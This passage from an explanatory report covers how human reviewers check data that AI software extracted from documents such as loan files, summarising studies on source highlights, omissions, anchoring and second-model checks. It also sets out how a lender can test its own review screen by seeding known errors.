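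A reviewer facing a wrong-instance error doesn't get independent evidence of the kind Kim and colleagues provided. She is closer to the students who had highlights, because whatever contradicts the value is elsewhere in the text. Like her, the students had the full text and could judge the answers from it. But checking a simple amount doesn't take several steps of reasoning, as the students' task did, so the 17-point fall in their catch rate isn't an estimate of the effect of a box on a payslip.

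The physicians wrote down their own answer before they saw CORA's, so a disagreement was obvious. A reviewer normally sees the extracted value first and has no answer of her own to compare it with. If she accepts a wrong value, it may be because she never considered another one.

Errors were also much more common in these experiments than in the loan files of LandingAI's customer. Half of the answers in the student pool and half of Theta's were wrong. About one in eight of CORA's answers were wrong on the questions that three physicians rated. Each participant judged eight to 16 answers, whereas a reviewer may check hundreds of values in a day and find that nearly all match their boxes. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people keep reading around the highlight after that much practice.

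## Which errors can a reviewer not see in the highlighted region?

How much a reviewer misses by reading only the highlighted region depends on the error. In the invented loan file, the misread digit is inside that region, but the missing repayment is on another page. The table lists what the reviewer can learn about each error from the highlighted region, the label or heading next to it, and the rest of the document.

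| Fault | Highlighted region | Label or heading | Rest of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread digit: 4,332.00 instead of 4,832.00 | Shows the error | Adds nothing | Year-to-date pay confirms 4,832.00 |
| Wrong-instance error: 38,656.00 as this period's pay | Matches the field | "Year to date" shows the error | The next column has the right amount |
| Superseded value: closing balance of 6,214.70 | Matches the field | "Closing balance" seems to confirm it | Page 5 shows the error |
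| Omission: second repayment of 185.00 | Matches the repayment that is there | Adds nothing | Page 4 has the missing repayment |
| Wrong calculation: monthly income of 9,664.00 | Shows a correct input, 4,832.00 | Shows the error only if it gives the pay interval | Dates and year-to-date pay reveal the interval |
| Wrong link: box on a transfer of 312.00 | Amount matches the field | "Transfer from savings" shows that the box is wrong | The line for 3 April shows that the value is right |

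The table is based on where the evidence appears in this one file. It lists what a careful reader could find, but reviewers may find less in practice.

A reviewer who checks only the highlighted region can catch just the misread digit, and may miss even that if the region is an excerpt of OCR text or a blurred scan. The year-to-date total of 38,656.00 would then reveal the error, because eight payslips of 4,332.00 add up to only 34,656.00.

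A reviewer can catch the wrong-instance error here by reading the column heading, but catching other errors of this type means looking further from the highlight. Suppose the file also contains a payslip for the applicant's husband, who works for the same employer. If the software enters his pay as hers, the amount matches the highlighted figure and the heading correctly reads "gross pay, this period". The reviewer can see the error only from the name at the top of the page. On a bank statement, the account holder's name may appear only on the first page, several pages before the highlighted transaction.

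Reading the label on the superseded balance may make the reviewer more confident in the wrong figure. The label for 6,214.70 on page 2 is "closing balance", and nothing near it mentions the returned deposit. She could read all of page 2 carefully and still accept the figure.

A reviewer has to do some reasoning as well as reading to find the calculation error. Dividing the year-to-date pay by this period's pay shows that the employer had issued eight payslips by 17 April. An employer who paid on the 15th and the last day of each month would have issued only seven, so doubling the pay must be wrong. The April bank statement is less helpful because it would show two salary payments, on 3 and 17 April, which looks like pay twice a month.

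The wrong link is unusual because the extracted value is correct. With a tight box around the amount, the reviewer sees 312.00 in both the field and the box and rightly accepts it, although she has looked at the wrong transaction. A box around the whole line also shows "transfer from savings", which could lead her to reject the correct value.

### An omission has no region to open

A source link starts from an extracted value, so a blank field usually has no highlighted region. To check a blank field, the reviewer has to search the document herself, and she can be sure the blank is correct only after reading every page where the value might be. Many blanks are correct, such as the overtime field for an employee who worked no overtime, so most of these searches would presumably turn up nothing.

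When a field is blank, she at least knows what to look for. The missing repayment is harder to notice because its field already contains a correct entry with an accurate box. The highlight speeds up confirming the 312.00 but not searching for other repayments.

Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). These shares may not apply to loan files, because a clinical note condenses a conversation, which gives the software more opportunity to leave things out than a form with fixed fields does.

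The CSIRO experiment didn't test omissions of this kind. Irons and colleagues used only fields that could be filled in from each of the three articles, so no participant had to decide whether a blank was correct.

### Passages that the software never retrieved

Irons and colleagues cite *Optimising Human–Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that people shown passages were "more prone to missing key information" than people who could search the full text. Information did go missing in that study, but the cause seems to have been the software's search rather than the way people read.

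Butcher and colleagues built ELICIT, a tool to extract facts from criminal justice documents. One test used 20 judges' sentencing remarks from British murder cases, which ran from 500 to 14,000 words. The facts included the victim's sex, the defendant's relationship to the victim and whether the killing was premeditated. Five automatic methods, including keyword search and language models, each looked for relevant text and suggested an answer. The reviewer saw the suggestions with short snippets and could open a window with more of the surrounding text.

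With one suggestion from each method, the data contained on average only 56% of the information in the answer key (a recall of 0.56). With up to three, recall rose to 0.78, and average review time rose from 102 to 227 seconds per document. Review time didn't depend on the document's length. For documents of 4,000 words or more, reviewing single suggestions was at least ten times as fast as reading and extracting by hand.

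Butcher and colleagues attribute the missing information to passages that the software failed to retrieve. The large improvement with more suggestions supports this, because additional snippets can include a fact that was missing from the screen. In a second test, on chat logs, the version with single suggestions found no candidates for one of the ten target behaviours, so the reviewer had nothing to confirm for it.

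The reviewers were also the study's own authors, and one of them both helped extract the sentencing facts by hand and used ELICIT on the same kind of documents. The hand-extracted facts served as the answer key, so the study couldn't measure how much people miss when they read the full text. The study is still the most direct evidence here about extracted fields. A reviewer who sees only retrieved passages can't add facts that appear only in passages the retrieval missed.

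In the loan file, a search for "loan repayment" might return the line for 312.00 but miss the direct debit of 185.00 if the second lender's name doesn't include the word "loan". The reviewer could judge every passage the search returned correctly and still understate the applicant's debts.

In the sentencing test, the reviewer made the wrong choice in five of 260 validations, which Butcher and colleagues attribute to contradictions within the retrieved snippets. In one case, she marked a killing as not premeditated after reading that the judge couldn't find a lack of premeditation that would count in the defendant's favour. The judge also didn't find a significant degree of planning, but that sentence, like the amendment on page 5 of the bank statement, was outside the text she had read.

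### Clinicians who added fewer annotations of their own

Even reviewers who have the whole document might stop looking for what the software missed. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* with 18 medical students and graduates. The participants marked every medical concept in a set of patient notes, such as a disease or a procedure, and gave each one a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000.

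In the first stage, the clinicians themselves chose all the text to mark. In the second, most of them received notes in which software had already marked the easier concepts, about 76% of the total, and suggested a label for each. They could accept, change or delete these suggestions, and had to add the remaining concepts themselves.

Clinicians who saw the software's suggestions corrected most of the wrong labels, with the median clinician accepting 17% of them unchanged. But they added a median of 58% of the concepts that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. The gap was wider for compound terms such as "decompensated CHF", a form of heart failure, where the medians were 31% and 64%.

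Only three clinicians worked without suggestions in the second stage, so the 74% is a rough figure. Comparing each person's results across the two stages is more convincing. The share of unmarked concepts that clinicians found fell by an average of 12% once they had suggestions, while it rose by 4% for those who still had none. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and only one person with suggestions did better than before.

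The clinicians didn't notice the change. All of those with suggestions said the marks made it easier to find the remaining concepts. One reported double-checking for unmarked concepts, but the share that clinician found had fallen from 63% to 37%. The size of the drop wasn't related to a clinician's accuracy in the first stage, so choosing the most skilled reviewers might not prevent it.

#### Fewer omissions, but the same ones as the software

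Suggestions still made the annotations slightly more complete, because people working alone also missed some of the easy concepts. Suppose a note contains 100 concepts and the software marks 76. At the published rates, clinicians with suggestions would miss about 11, and clinicians without them would miss about 15. But about 10 of the 11 would be concepts the software also missed, compared with 6 of the 15.

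A lender's extraction software could reduce the total number of omissions while making reviewers less likely to find its own omissions. A separate person working from the original document would be more likely to catch them than a reviewer who starts from the software's output.

Levy and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern. Video showed that some fast workers dealt with all the suggestions first and then scanned the rest of the text. Reviewers who check a loan file field by field could fall into a similar routine and look for missing facts last, if at all. But the clinicians were looking for concepts in patient notes, and nothing in a note indicates how many remain. A loan form lists the facts that the lender needs, so a reviewer can see that a field is blank. The result therefore seems more relevant to the list of repayments than to a blank date of birth.

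The study also suggests that reviewers may not use a heading even when they can see it. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, although the screen showed the label's category and a button would have opened its definition. A reviewer who checks a payslip just as quickly could overlook the words "year to date" directly above the highlighted amount.

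Medical images raise the same concern, since software can mark part of a scan and draw attention away from the rest. Levy and colleagues think their findings may extend to such images, but they tested only text. They also cite a study in which a decision aid helped weaker radiologists but made the best ones less accurate. That result doesn't show whether the best radiologists made their extra mistakes by neglecting unmarked areas.

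### Do people miss omissions more than other errors?

Omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader must notice something that isn't there, according to *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech.

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) counts against this. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the researchers examined whether the physicians removed them before sending the replies. The medical information service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

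Fox and colleagues report that these physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They conclude that having more trouble with omissions is probably specific to AI reviewers, but the evidence for this is thin. With 20 physicians, a catch rate of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%, so the experiment could easily miss a sizeable difference. Four errors are also too few to represent all the ways a draft can be wrong or incomplete.

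Even if people catch wrong details and omissions equally often in a message, they may not do so on a verification screen. A physician probably knows what a good reply should include, such as a warning about a drug, and can notice when it is missing. A loan reviewer knows nothing about the applicant that would lead her to expect a second lender. A highlight box also helps her find a misread digit but not an omission, so it could lead her to catch misread digits more often than omissions, a difference the physicians didn't have.

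### Asking a second model what is missing

A lender could have a second language model compare the document with the extracted data and report anything missing. Fox and colleagues tested models in a similar role, as judges that each read a consultation transcript and a clinical note about it and looked for problems.

Fox and colleagues first listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the note until it covered them, so that they would know exactly what was missing from any flawed copy. They then made flawed copies by deleting, adding or altering one fact. Their main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

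Those scores come from comparing two versions of a note, whereas a lender would have only one version of its data. When judges saw a single note, no design reliably flagged incomplete notes more often than complete ones. Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and optimising the prompt automatically changed how readily the judges reported a problem, but didn't make them usefully better at telling which notes had one.

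Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" fails because it gives the model nothing specific to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. They built two versions of this method:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
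| Both steps in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both versions still missed most of the omissions. They also failed when the note mentioned the deleted fact elsewhere. The cut-off scores from the benchmark didn't carry over to real notes from commercial products, and Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate the single prompt.

Suppose 50 of a lender's 1,000 loan files lack a fact they should contain. At the benchmark's rates, the single prompt would find about 18 of the 50 and falsely flag about 59 of the other files. The separate steps would find about 12 and falsely flag about 26. A lender that treated unflagged files as complete would miss most of the omissions with either method.

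The study did not test bank statements or forms, so the rates could be quite different for loan files. A blank date of birth field shows what is missing, so a model can search for it directly. For the repayments, Fox and colleagues' results suggest asking the model to list every payment to a lender in the statement and then check each one against the extracted data. The list would include the 185.00 payment and its location on page 4, which a reviewer could open like any other source.

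This works only if the first list is complete. In a test on consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote themselves, the model recovered 646 of 650 known facts. Scanned statements could be harder, because a line that OCR misreads or skips may be missing from both the first extraction and the list meant to check it.

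## Which changes to the display or the procedure lead reviewers to read more carefully?

Helping reviewers compare digits wouldn't be enough to catch the errors language models made in a recent medical test. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) compared values extracted by models from 52 medical studies with the values in published reviews. Of the 1,003 differences, about 30% were model errors. In 138 cases, a model left out a row or wrongly recorded a value as not reported. In another 160, it took a value from the wrong treatment group, time point, column or context. These two groups make up nearly all of the model errors. Most of the other differences came from the reference data, the reviews' conventions or the scoring. The sample favoured difficult fields, and scanned payslips would presumably produce more misread digits than published papers do.

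The table lists six changes that might help reviewers notice such errors. None of the experiments described here tested a change by planting wrong values in extracted fields and giving the change to only some reviewers. For field checking, five of the six are therefore proposals based on reasoning. There is some evidence on the sixth, which is having reviewers answer before they see the extracted value. The Data Abstraction Assistant trial compared a similar procedure with ordinary checking, though it used answers from people instead of software.

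| Change | Faults it could reveal in the loan file | Task in the nearest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Show the row, label and page heading | Wrong-instance error, wrong link | Judging facts extracted from science news |
| Show other matches and other candidates | Wrong-instance error, superseded value, wrong link | Revising claims about research papers |
| Mark fields with no source | Blank field, invented value | Answering questions about summaries of medical notes |
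| Separate exact matches from inferred ones | Wrong calculation | Checking summaries of news articles |
| Hide the value until the reviewer has answered | Misread digit, and more if the box is hidden too | Extracting data from medical papers |
| Read every page before opening the fields | Omission, superseded value | Editing text about research papers |

### The row, the label and the page heading

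The software could extend a tight box to include the row label and column heading, and repeat the employee's name and the pay date from the top of the page. A reviewer could then notice a wrong-instance error or a misplaced link without searching the page, but the superseded balance would still look right.

Reviewers may need context more for highlighted numbers than for highlighted text. *EndoExtract* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts more than 150 fields from ultrasound reports and highlights the evidence in the original PDF. One workshop participant found that the highlights made text easier to judge, but still had to work out what each number referred to in the report.

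EndoExtract nevertheless requires reviewers to check only five fields, all of which call for interpretation. Li and colleagues chose this rule after watching two research assistants, who trusted numerical fields and doubted interpretive ones. Under the same rule, a lender would leave all six faults in the loan file unreviewed, because each involves an amount.

The CSIRO experiment can't show whether headings help, because the researchers invented its wrong answers instead of taking them from elsewhere in the article.

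Extra context takes time to read, and the software can attach the wrong heading. On a bank statement, the account holder's name may be several pages from the transaction. If the software repeats a name from another person's statement, the reviewer gets a false confirmation. Even a correct heading helps only if she reads it, and Levy and colleagues' study suggests she may not.

### Other matches and other candidates

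A search for 312.00 finds both the transfer from savings and the loan repayment. If the screen shows both lines, the reviewer can pick the right one without searching page 3. But a search for the superseded balance of 6,214.70 may find only the figure on page 2. To reveal the amendment, the software has to show other candidates for the same field, including the 4,714.70 on page 5.

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested a display that splits an AI-written sentence about research into separate claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. Clicking an excerpt opens its source paper at the highlighted passage, next to a short explanation of how the passage relates to the claim.

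Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this display and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that answered questions about the cited papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims 4.00 on average with the evidence display and 2.87 with the chatbot. The averages for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07. Both differences were statistically significant.

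Listing the contradicting evidence may have contributed to this result. Eight participants included both sides in a rewritten claim, and six of them used the evidence display to do so. However, only seven of the 15 participants filtered the list for direct contradictions. Kambhamettu and colleagues also tested all the features together, so they can't attribute the improvement to any one feature.

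The display made it easy to read around an excerpt, but only six participants clearly looked at anything else in a paper they had opened. The median participant opened 20 excerpts in ten minutes, or at most 30 seconds each on average. A reviewer going through a loan file at that pace might open the right page and still miss an amendment.

Showing reviewers alternative values helps only if the right value is among them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why an AI's suggestion was better than one alternative. People who saw these explanations followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw an explanation of the suggestion alone. A likely reason is that whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative was even worse. Similarly, if a payslip screen offers only an incorrect 38,656.00 and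 the tax deducted as candidates for gross pay, the reviewer has good reason to keep 38,656.00.

Showing every candidate would be impractical, because the 76,000 candidates in Zhou and colleagues' sample average about 69 per field in each document. A screen could show only the two or three with the highest scores, but it might then leave out the correct one.

### Fields with no source

A screen can mark blank fields and values for which the software found no matching text. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used missing links as a warning in AI-written summaries of medical notes. Each phrase with a source has a light blue background, and pointing at the phrase highlights the matching passage in the note. A phrase without the background may have no basis in the note.

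Twenty people each answered four questions about summaries containing real errors made by GPT-4, two with links and two without. Each question required them to select every correct option from a list of five. They answered 28 of 40 questions correctly (70%) with links and 5 of 40 (12.5%) without. The average time fell from 2.9 minutes without links to 1.8 with them. People were no more confident with links than without.

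Links from the summary to the source note could lead to text that contradicted the summary. In one example, the summary reported additional tests to monitor blood pressure, while the linked line in the note called the condition stable. On a payslip, a link would reveal a similar contradiction only if the extraction software found the gross pay line by the field's name instead of searching for the extracted value.

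The experiment doesn't show how much the missing links helped, because Kambhamettu and colleagues didn't separate them from links to contradicting text. The questions also directed people to the relevant subject, and a typical note was only about 300 words long. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that links could make reading shallower and discourage people from reading the whole source.

A participant in the EndoExtract workshop said that highlighted evidence made it unnecessary to check every item and possible to skim some sections. The participant preferred a blank to an unsupported value and asked for empty fields to be marked so that reviewers wouldn't have to hunt for them. Li and colleagues list false security as a major risk because on-screen cues could encourage skimming that misses errors. The workshop had only four experts, and the walkthrough covered a single report. Li and colleagues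 measured neither missed errors nor review time, so this is an early account of how people might use the tool.

Reviewers could also learn to ignore warnings if there are too many. At the 7.5% no-match rate that Harikrishnan and colleagues found on familiar documents, a file of fifty fields would have about four warnings. Some would be on correct values, and none would flag the missing repayment of 185.00.

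### Exact and inferred matches

The same blue box can mean that the software copied a number from the page, converted it or calculated it. If each case had its own label, the reviewer would know what to check. With "same text on page 1", she would look at the heading, and with "calculated as 4,832.00 × 2", she could question the multiplication. Showing the calculation is probably more useful here than a match score.

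Links based on meaning need a label too. In *Traceable Text*, the phrase "sore throat and cough" links to "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that often but not always causes those symptoms. The highlight looks the same as one on identical text. When experts checked 159 links, they judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

But "exact match" could sound like approval, even of a wrong-instance error, so a label such as "text found" would be safer.

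*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether the source supports each claim in a summary, contradicts it or provides too little evidence. Colours then direct readers to the doubtful sentences. In one example, a summary sentence says Hurricane Harvey gained strength over unusually warm water and made landfall as a Category 5 storm. Its background is part green and part red because the sources support the first claim but describe a Category 4 storm. Opening the sentence shows the judgment and evidence for each claim.

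Xu and colleagues tested the system with 18 people, but everyone saw the colours, so the experiment did not test their effect. It varied only whether the screen arranged 60 source documents in a plain list, by their relation to the summary, or by topic. The last two arrangements both raised the average score on ten tasks from 6.33 to 8.61, mainly by helping people identify topics and relevant documents. The arrangement had no significant overall effect on finding contradicted or unsupported claims.

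Participants could probably find those claims by reading the labels already on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether colours help people find errors, or whether people notice when the language model has chosen the wrong colour. A green label beside the superseded closing balance could make reviewers more likely to miss the error, since people in the CSIRO experiment missed more errors when an AI argued for the answer.

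### Answering before seeing the value

People who see an AI's recommendation first tend to anchor their own judgment on it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that this happens less often when people make a provisional decision beforehand. For example, a reviewer could type the gross pay from the payslip before the software shows the value it extracted.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways to interrupt automatic acceptance of AI suggestions in an experiment with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to click to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

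Cognitive forcing designs, which require extra thinking from the user, significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A lender might therefore get complaints about the procedure that catches the most errors, and see the smallest gains among reviewers who dislike the extra thinking.

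Later results have been mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants. In the experiment with contrastive explanations, answering first also seemed to lose its benefit when the AI then argued against the person's choice. After the reviewer types 4,832.00, showing her both amounts and their places on the page may be better than showing her an argument for 38,656.00.

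#### Hiding the box as well

If the interface hides the value but shows its region, the reviewer's answer still depends on the software's choice of region. If the box surrounds 38,656.00, she will probably type 38,656.00, and the software will treat her answer as confirmation. She would catch a misread digit, but the box would lead her to repeat a wrong-instance error. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another reason for caution. In its experiment, people who saw an explanation without the AI's recommendation overrelied more than those with other kinds of assistance, although the explanations seemed to help them learn.

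The reviewer would answer more independently if she saw the whole page without the highlight box or the extracted value. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing designs merely delay the machine's recommendation and give no useful information about other options. This objection matters less for a payslip, because she can see all the printed amounts. She could still miss a later amendment if she stops reading at page 2.

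Having reviewers find every value themselves would remove much of the time saved by extraction. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, independent extraction took about 66 minutes longer per paper than ordinary verification and resulted in perhaps one fewer error per form. A lender could have reviewers search for only a few values where a mistake would be costly, such as income and debts.

Using two reviewers doesn't by itself prevent anchoring on the AI's value. In Kosuri and colleagues' system, two reviewers work without seeing each other's entries, but both see the AI's value. If both accept a wrong value, the screen marks the field as agreed, and the person who settles disagreements has nothing to resolve. A reviewer who changes a value must attach her own supporting quotation. This keeps the corrected value linked to the source, but it makes rejecting a value more work than accepting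 it. The published evaluation covers extraction quality, so it doesn't show how either rule affects reviewers.

### A full-page pass for omissions

Reviewers could read the document before the fields open and mark every fact of a certain kind, such as each payment to a lender. They could then compare what they marked with the extracted repayments, and might notice the amended balance. The order might matter, since some fast workers in Levy and colleagues' study left the unmarked text until last. No experiment described here tests whether reversing the order reduces omissions.

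At the 46 seconds per page assumed in the earlier worked example, the pass would take just under four minutes for a five-page loan file and almost four hours for a 300-page client file. For long files, a lender would probably have to restrict it to certain pages, such as the transaction lists. The software can record that a page was on the screen, but not whether anybody read it.

Marking the text that the software has already used could shorten the search. In *Traceable Text*, holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that is linked to the summary. On page 4 of the bank statement, this would leave the payment of 185.00 unmarked, but also the applicant's grocery payments, so the reviewer would still have to read the unmarked lines.

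*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows omissions more directly by comparing claims in a chatbot's answer with claims in the source papers. Each relevant claim appears on a card with its supporting evidence. The card is blue-green if the answer includes the claim and red if not. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source sentences. While they worked, they could question a chatbot about four papers on Mars exploration. Their average trust in the chatbot was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary links, a statistically significant difference. Yet they edited the drafts about equally. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail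 and 0.73 with ordinary links.

It is hard to interpret why the amount of editing didn't change. PaperTrail checked the chatbot's answers rather than the draft participants were editing, so participants had to apply what they learned to a different text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also counted changed words rather than corrected errors, and an important correction may change only a few words. The result shows that lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more editing, but it doesn't show that participants overlooked the same number of mistakes.

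Participants gave practical reasons for not checking more. They had about 20 minutes per task, and answers to new questions took around 90 seconds on average. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another found the screen cluttered on a small laptop, and participants on average rated PaperTrail less usable than ordinary links. A lender that adds a full-page pass without reducing the number of files each reviewer must finish would create the same time pressure.

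## How can an organisation test whether its own display helps?

A lender can test its own display by seeding loan files with known errors and comparing how many its reviewers catch with and without highlights. Both versions of the screen need to show the whole document and the same extracted values in the same order. If the highlighted version also hides some pages or marks uncertain values, the lender can't tell how much of any difference came from the highlights.

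The lender can randomly assign either reviewers or files to the two screens. If each reviewer uses only one screen, habits can't carry over from the other. For example, a reviewer who switched from plain pages to highlighted ones might keep reading as closely as before. If each reviewer uses both screens, with files assigned at random, the trial needs fewer reviewers because it compares each person's work on one screen with their work on the other. In both designs, every file should appear on both screens, but to different reviewers, so that neither screen gets harder files.

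### Seeding the six faults

The table shows how a tester could seed each fault in the invented loan file.

| Fault | What the tester changes | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digit | Enters 4,332.00 as gross pay | Change it to 4,832.00 |
| Wrong-instance error | Enters the year-to-date 38,656.00 as this period's pay | Change it to 4,832.00 |
| Superseded value | Enters the closing balance from page 2 | Change it to the 4,714.70 on page 5 |
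| Omission | Deletes the repayment of 185.00 and its box | Add the repayment |
| Wrong calculation | Enters 9,664.00 as monthly income | Change it to 10,469.33 |
| Wrong link | Moves the box for the 312.00 repayment to the transfer | Keep the value |

After changing a value, the tester should let the lender's usual software draw the box, because a box drawn by hand would probably be more accurate than the ones reviewers see at work.

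When a value is correct but its link is wrong, the tester compares how often reviewers with highlights reject the value with how often reviewers without highlights do.

The kinds of error planted in a test can change its result considerably. In Lijo's experiment, AI models reviewed AI-written briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo put at most one wrong figure in each brief: a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date figure, another company's figure, a figure with swapped digits, or a margin calculated from the wrong numerator. The reviewers caught 89% of the figures from another company and 44–67% of each other kind. Another company's figure was probably easier to catch because it appeared twice in the same brief.

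Three of those five kinds are wrong-instance errors, and the list does not include omissions, amended values or wrong links. A lender that copied the list would not learn how its reviewers handle a missing repayment.

Seeded errors can also be easier to catch than real ones, as Lijo warns. He planned to compare the two, but the model that wrote the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them. A lender's software will presumably make some mistakes, and the lender should report the catch rate for those separately. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors but only half of the real ones, the seeded errors are too obvious.

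One seeded error in a file of fifty fields makes 2% of the values wrong. Seeding ten per file would produce results sooner, but reviewers who keep finding errors may look harder than they do in their normal work. Lijo also cites research showing that people searching images often miss items that rarely appear.

### The answer key

The lender needs an answer key that doesn't depend on the software or on earlier reviews. Two people should enter every field from the original pages without seeing the extracted values, the highlights or each other's entries, and a third should settle any differences. Data that reviewers have already corrected can't serve as the key, because any error they missed would count as a right answer.

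The person who scores the results shouldn't know which screen each reviewer used. Lijo points out that an audit that misses the same share of errors in both groups can only make a real difference between them look smaller. But an audit can create a false difference if it finds one kind of error more easily than another, because the two screens may lead reviewers to miss different kinds.

The safest files to use are copies of closed applications, because a seeded error left in a live file could lead the lender to refuse someone a loan. If the lender does use live files, it has to hold back the data until it has replaced every seeded value with the one in the answer key, including values that reviewers have already changed, since their changes may also be wrong. The lender should keep the list of seeded errors outside the review system and check that the number removed equals the number seeded.

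A small pilot can show whether the equipment works. Partway through his main experiment, Lijo found that three company names contained an invisible character that made searches for them fail, and he had to rerun 23 trials. A test of a verification screen might have a similar fault, such as a seeded error that never appears or a log that doesn't record page turns.

### What time, corrections and clicks leave out

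For each screen, the lender should report the catch rate for each fault, the false rejection rate, and the time reviewers take. The time should include any work that a false rejection causes for colleagues.

A test that measures only time favours people who don't check. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One compares it with the companies' accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors for someone else to find.

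The share of values that reviewers change is no better a measure. Suppose ten of 200 values are wrong and reviewers correct eight of them, a change rate of 4%. If the rate falls to 2% the next month, the software may have made half as many errors, or reviewers may have caught only four of ten. False rejections make the figure even harder to interpret, because replacing a right value with a wrong one also counts as a change.

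A click on a source link shows that the reviewer opened the highlighted region, but not that she compared the digits. Some screens jump to the source whenever a reviewer selects a field, so she doesn't have to decide to open the region.

#### Did the reviewer look beyond the region?

Lijo's AI reviewers could see the companies' accounts only through a tool that displayed one line at a time, so the software could count each look-up. Nine look-ups covered everything in a brief. When Lijo set the number of look-ups, reviewers with none caught no errors, those with one caught 32%, those with three caught 48%, and those with nine caught them all.

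We can also tell from the log that reviewers who could choose how much to check missed errors because they looked too little, not because they misjudged what they saw. In the part of the experiment that varied what Lijo told them about the error rate, they corrected the wrong figure all 20 times they opened a line that exposed it. They missed 16 errors, all in briefs where they had opened no such line. People may both look too little and misjudge what they see.

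A lender can make a similar distinction by recording which pages reviewers open, scroll through or search. For the superseded balance, the lender would check whether the reviewer opened page 5 before she accepted 6,214.70. If she didn't, a procedure that sends her to later pages might help. If she did, she may need training in how a returned deposit changes a balance.

A page log can't show whether a reviewer read the column heading just above the highlighted box, because the heading was on the screen anyway. A small side study could hide everything outside the box until the reviewer clicks, or use an eye tracker. Both would make the work less natural. Kim and colleagues' participants opened far more links when a researcher was present, and an eye tracker might have the same effect.

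### How many seeded errors does the trial need?

Suppose the lender wants to be able to detect a fall in the catch rate as large as the one in the student experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, from 72.21% without highlights to 54.83% with them. The number of seeded errors needed in each group is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of finding a difference when there is none, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, at 80%. The formula gives 117 seeded errors per group.

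That number assumes that every result is independent, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer sees ten seeded errors and results within a reviewer correlate at 0.05, the lender has to multiply that number by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, so each group needs about 170 seeded errors. With one error per file, that means 17 reviewers in each group checking ten files each.

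Each reviewer could get two examples of each fault except the wrong link, which the lender would test separately on correct values. This gives 34 examples of each fault per group. A catch rate of 72% based on 34 errors has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the trial could show only large differences for a single fault. To detect the same 17-point fall for omissions alone, each group would need at least 117 omissions. A lender mainly worried about undisclosed debts might do better to seed mostly omissions.

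Smaller effects take much larger trials. Detecting a fall from 72% to 67% requires about 1,330 seeded errors per group, before the adjustment for reviewers. If the trial with 170 errors per group finds no difference, highlights could still be lowering the catch rate by up to about 12 points. The lender should therefore publish the confidence interval with the result, so that nobody takes "no significant difference" to mean "no harm".

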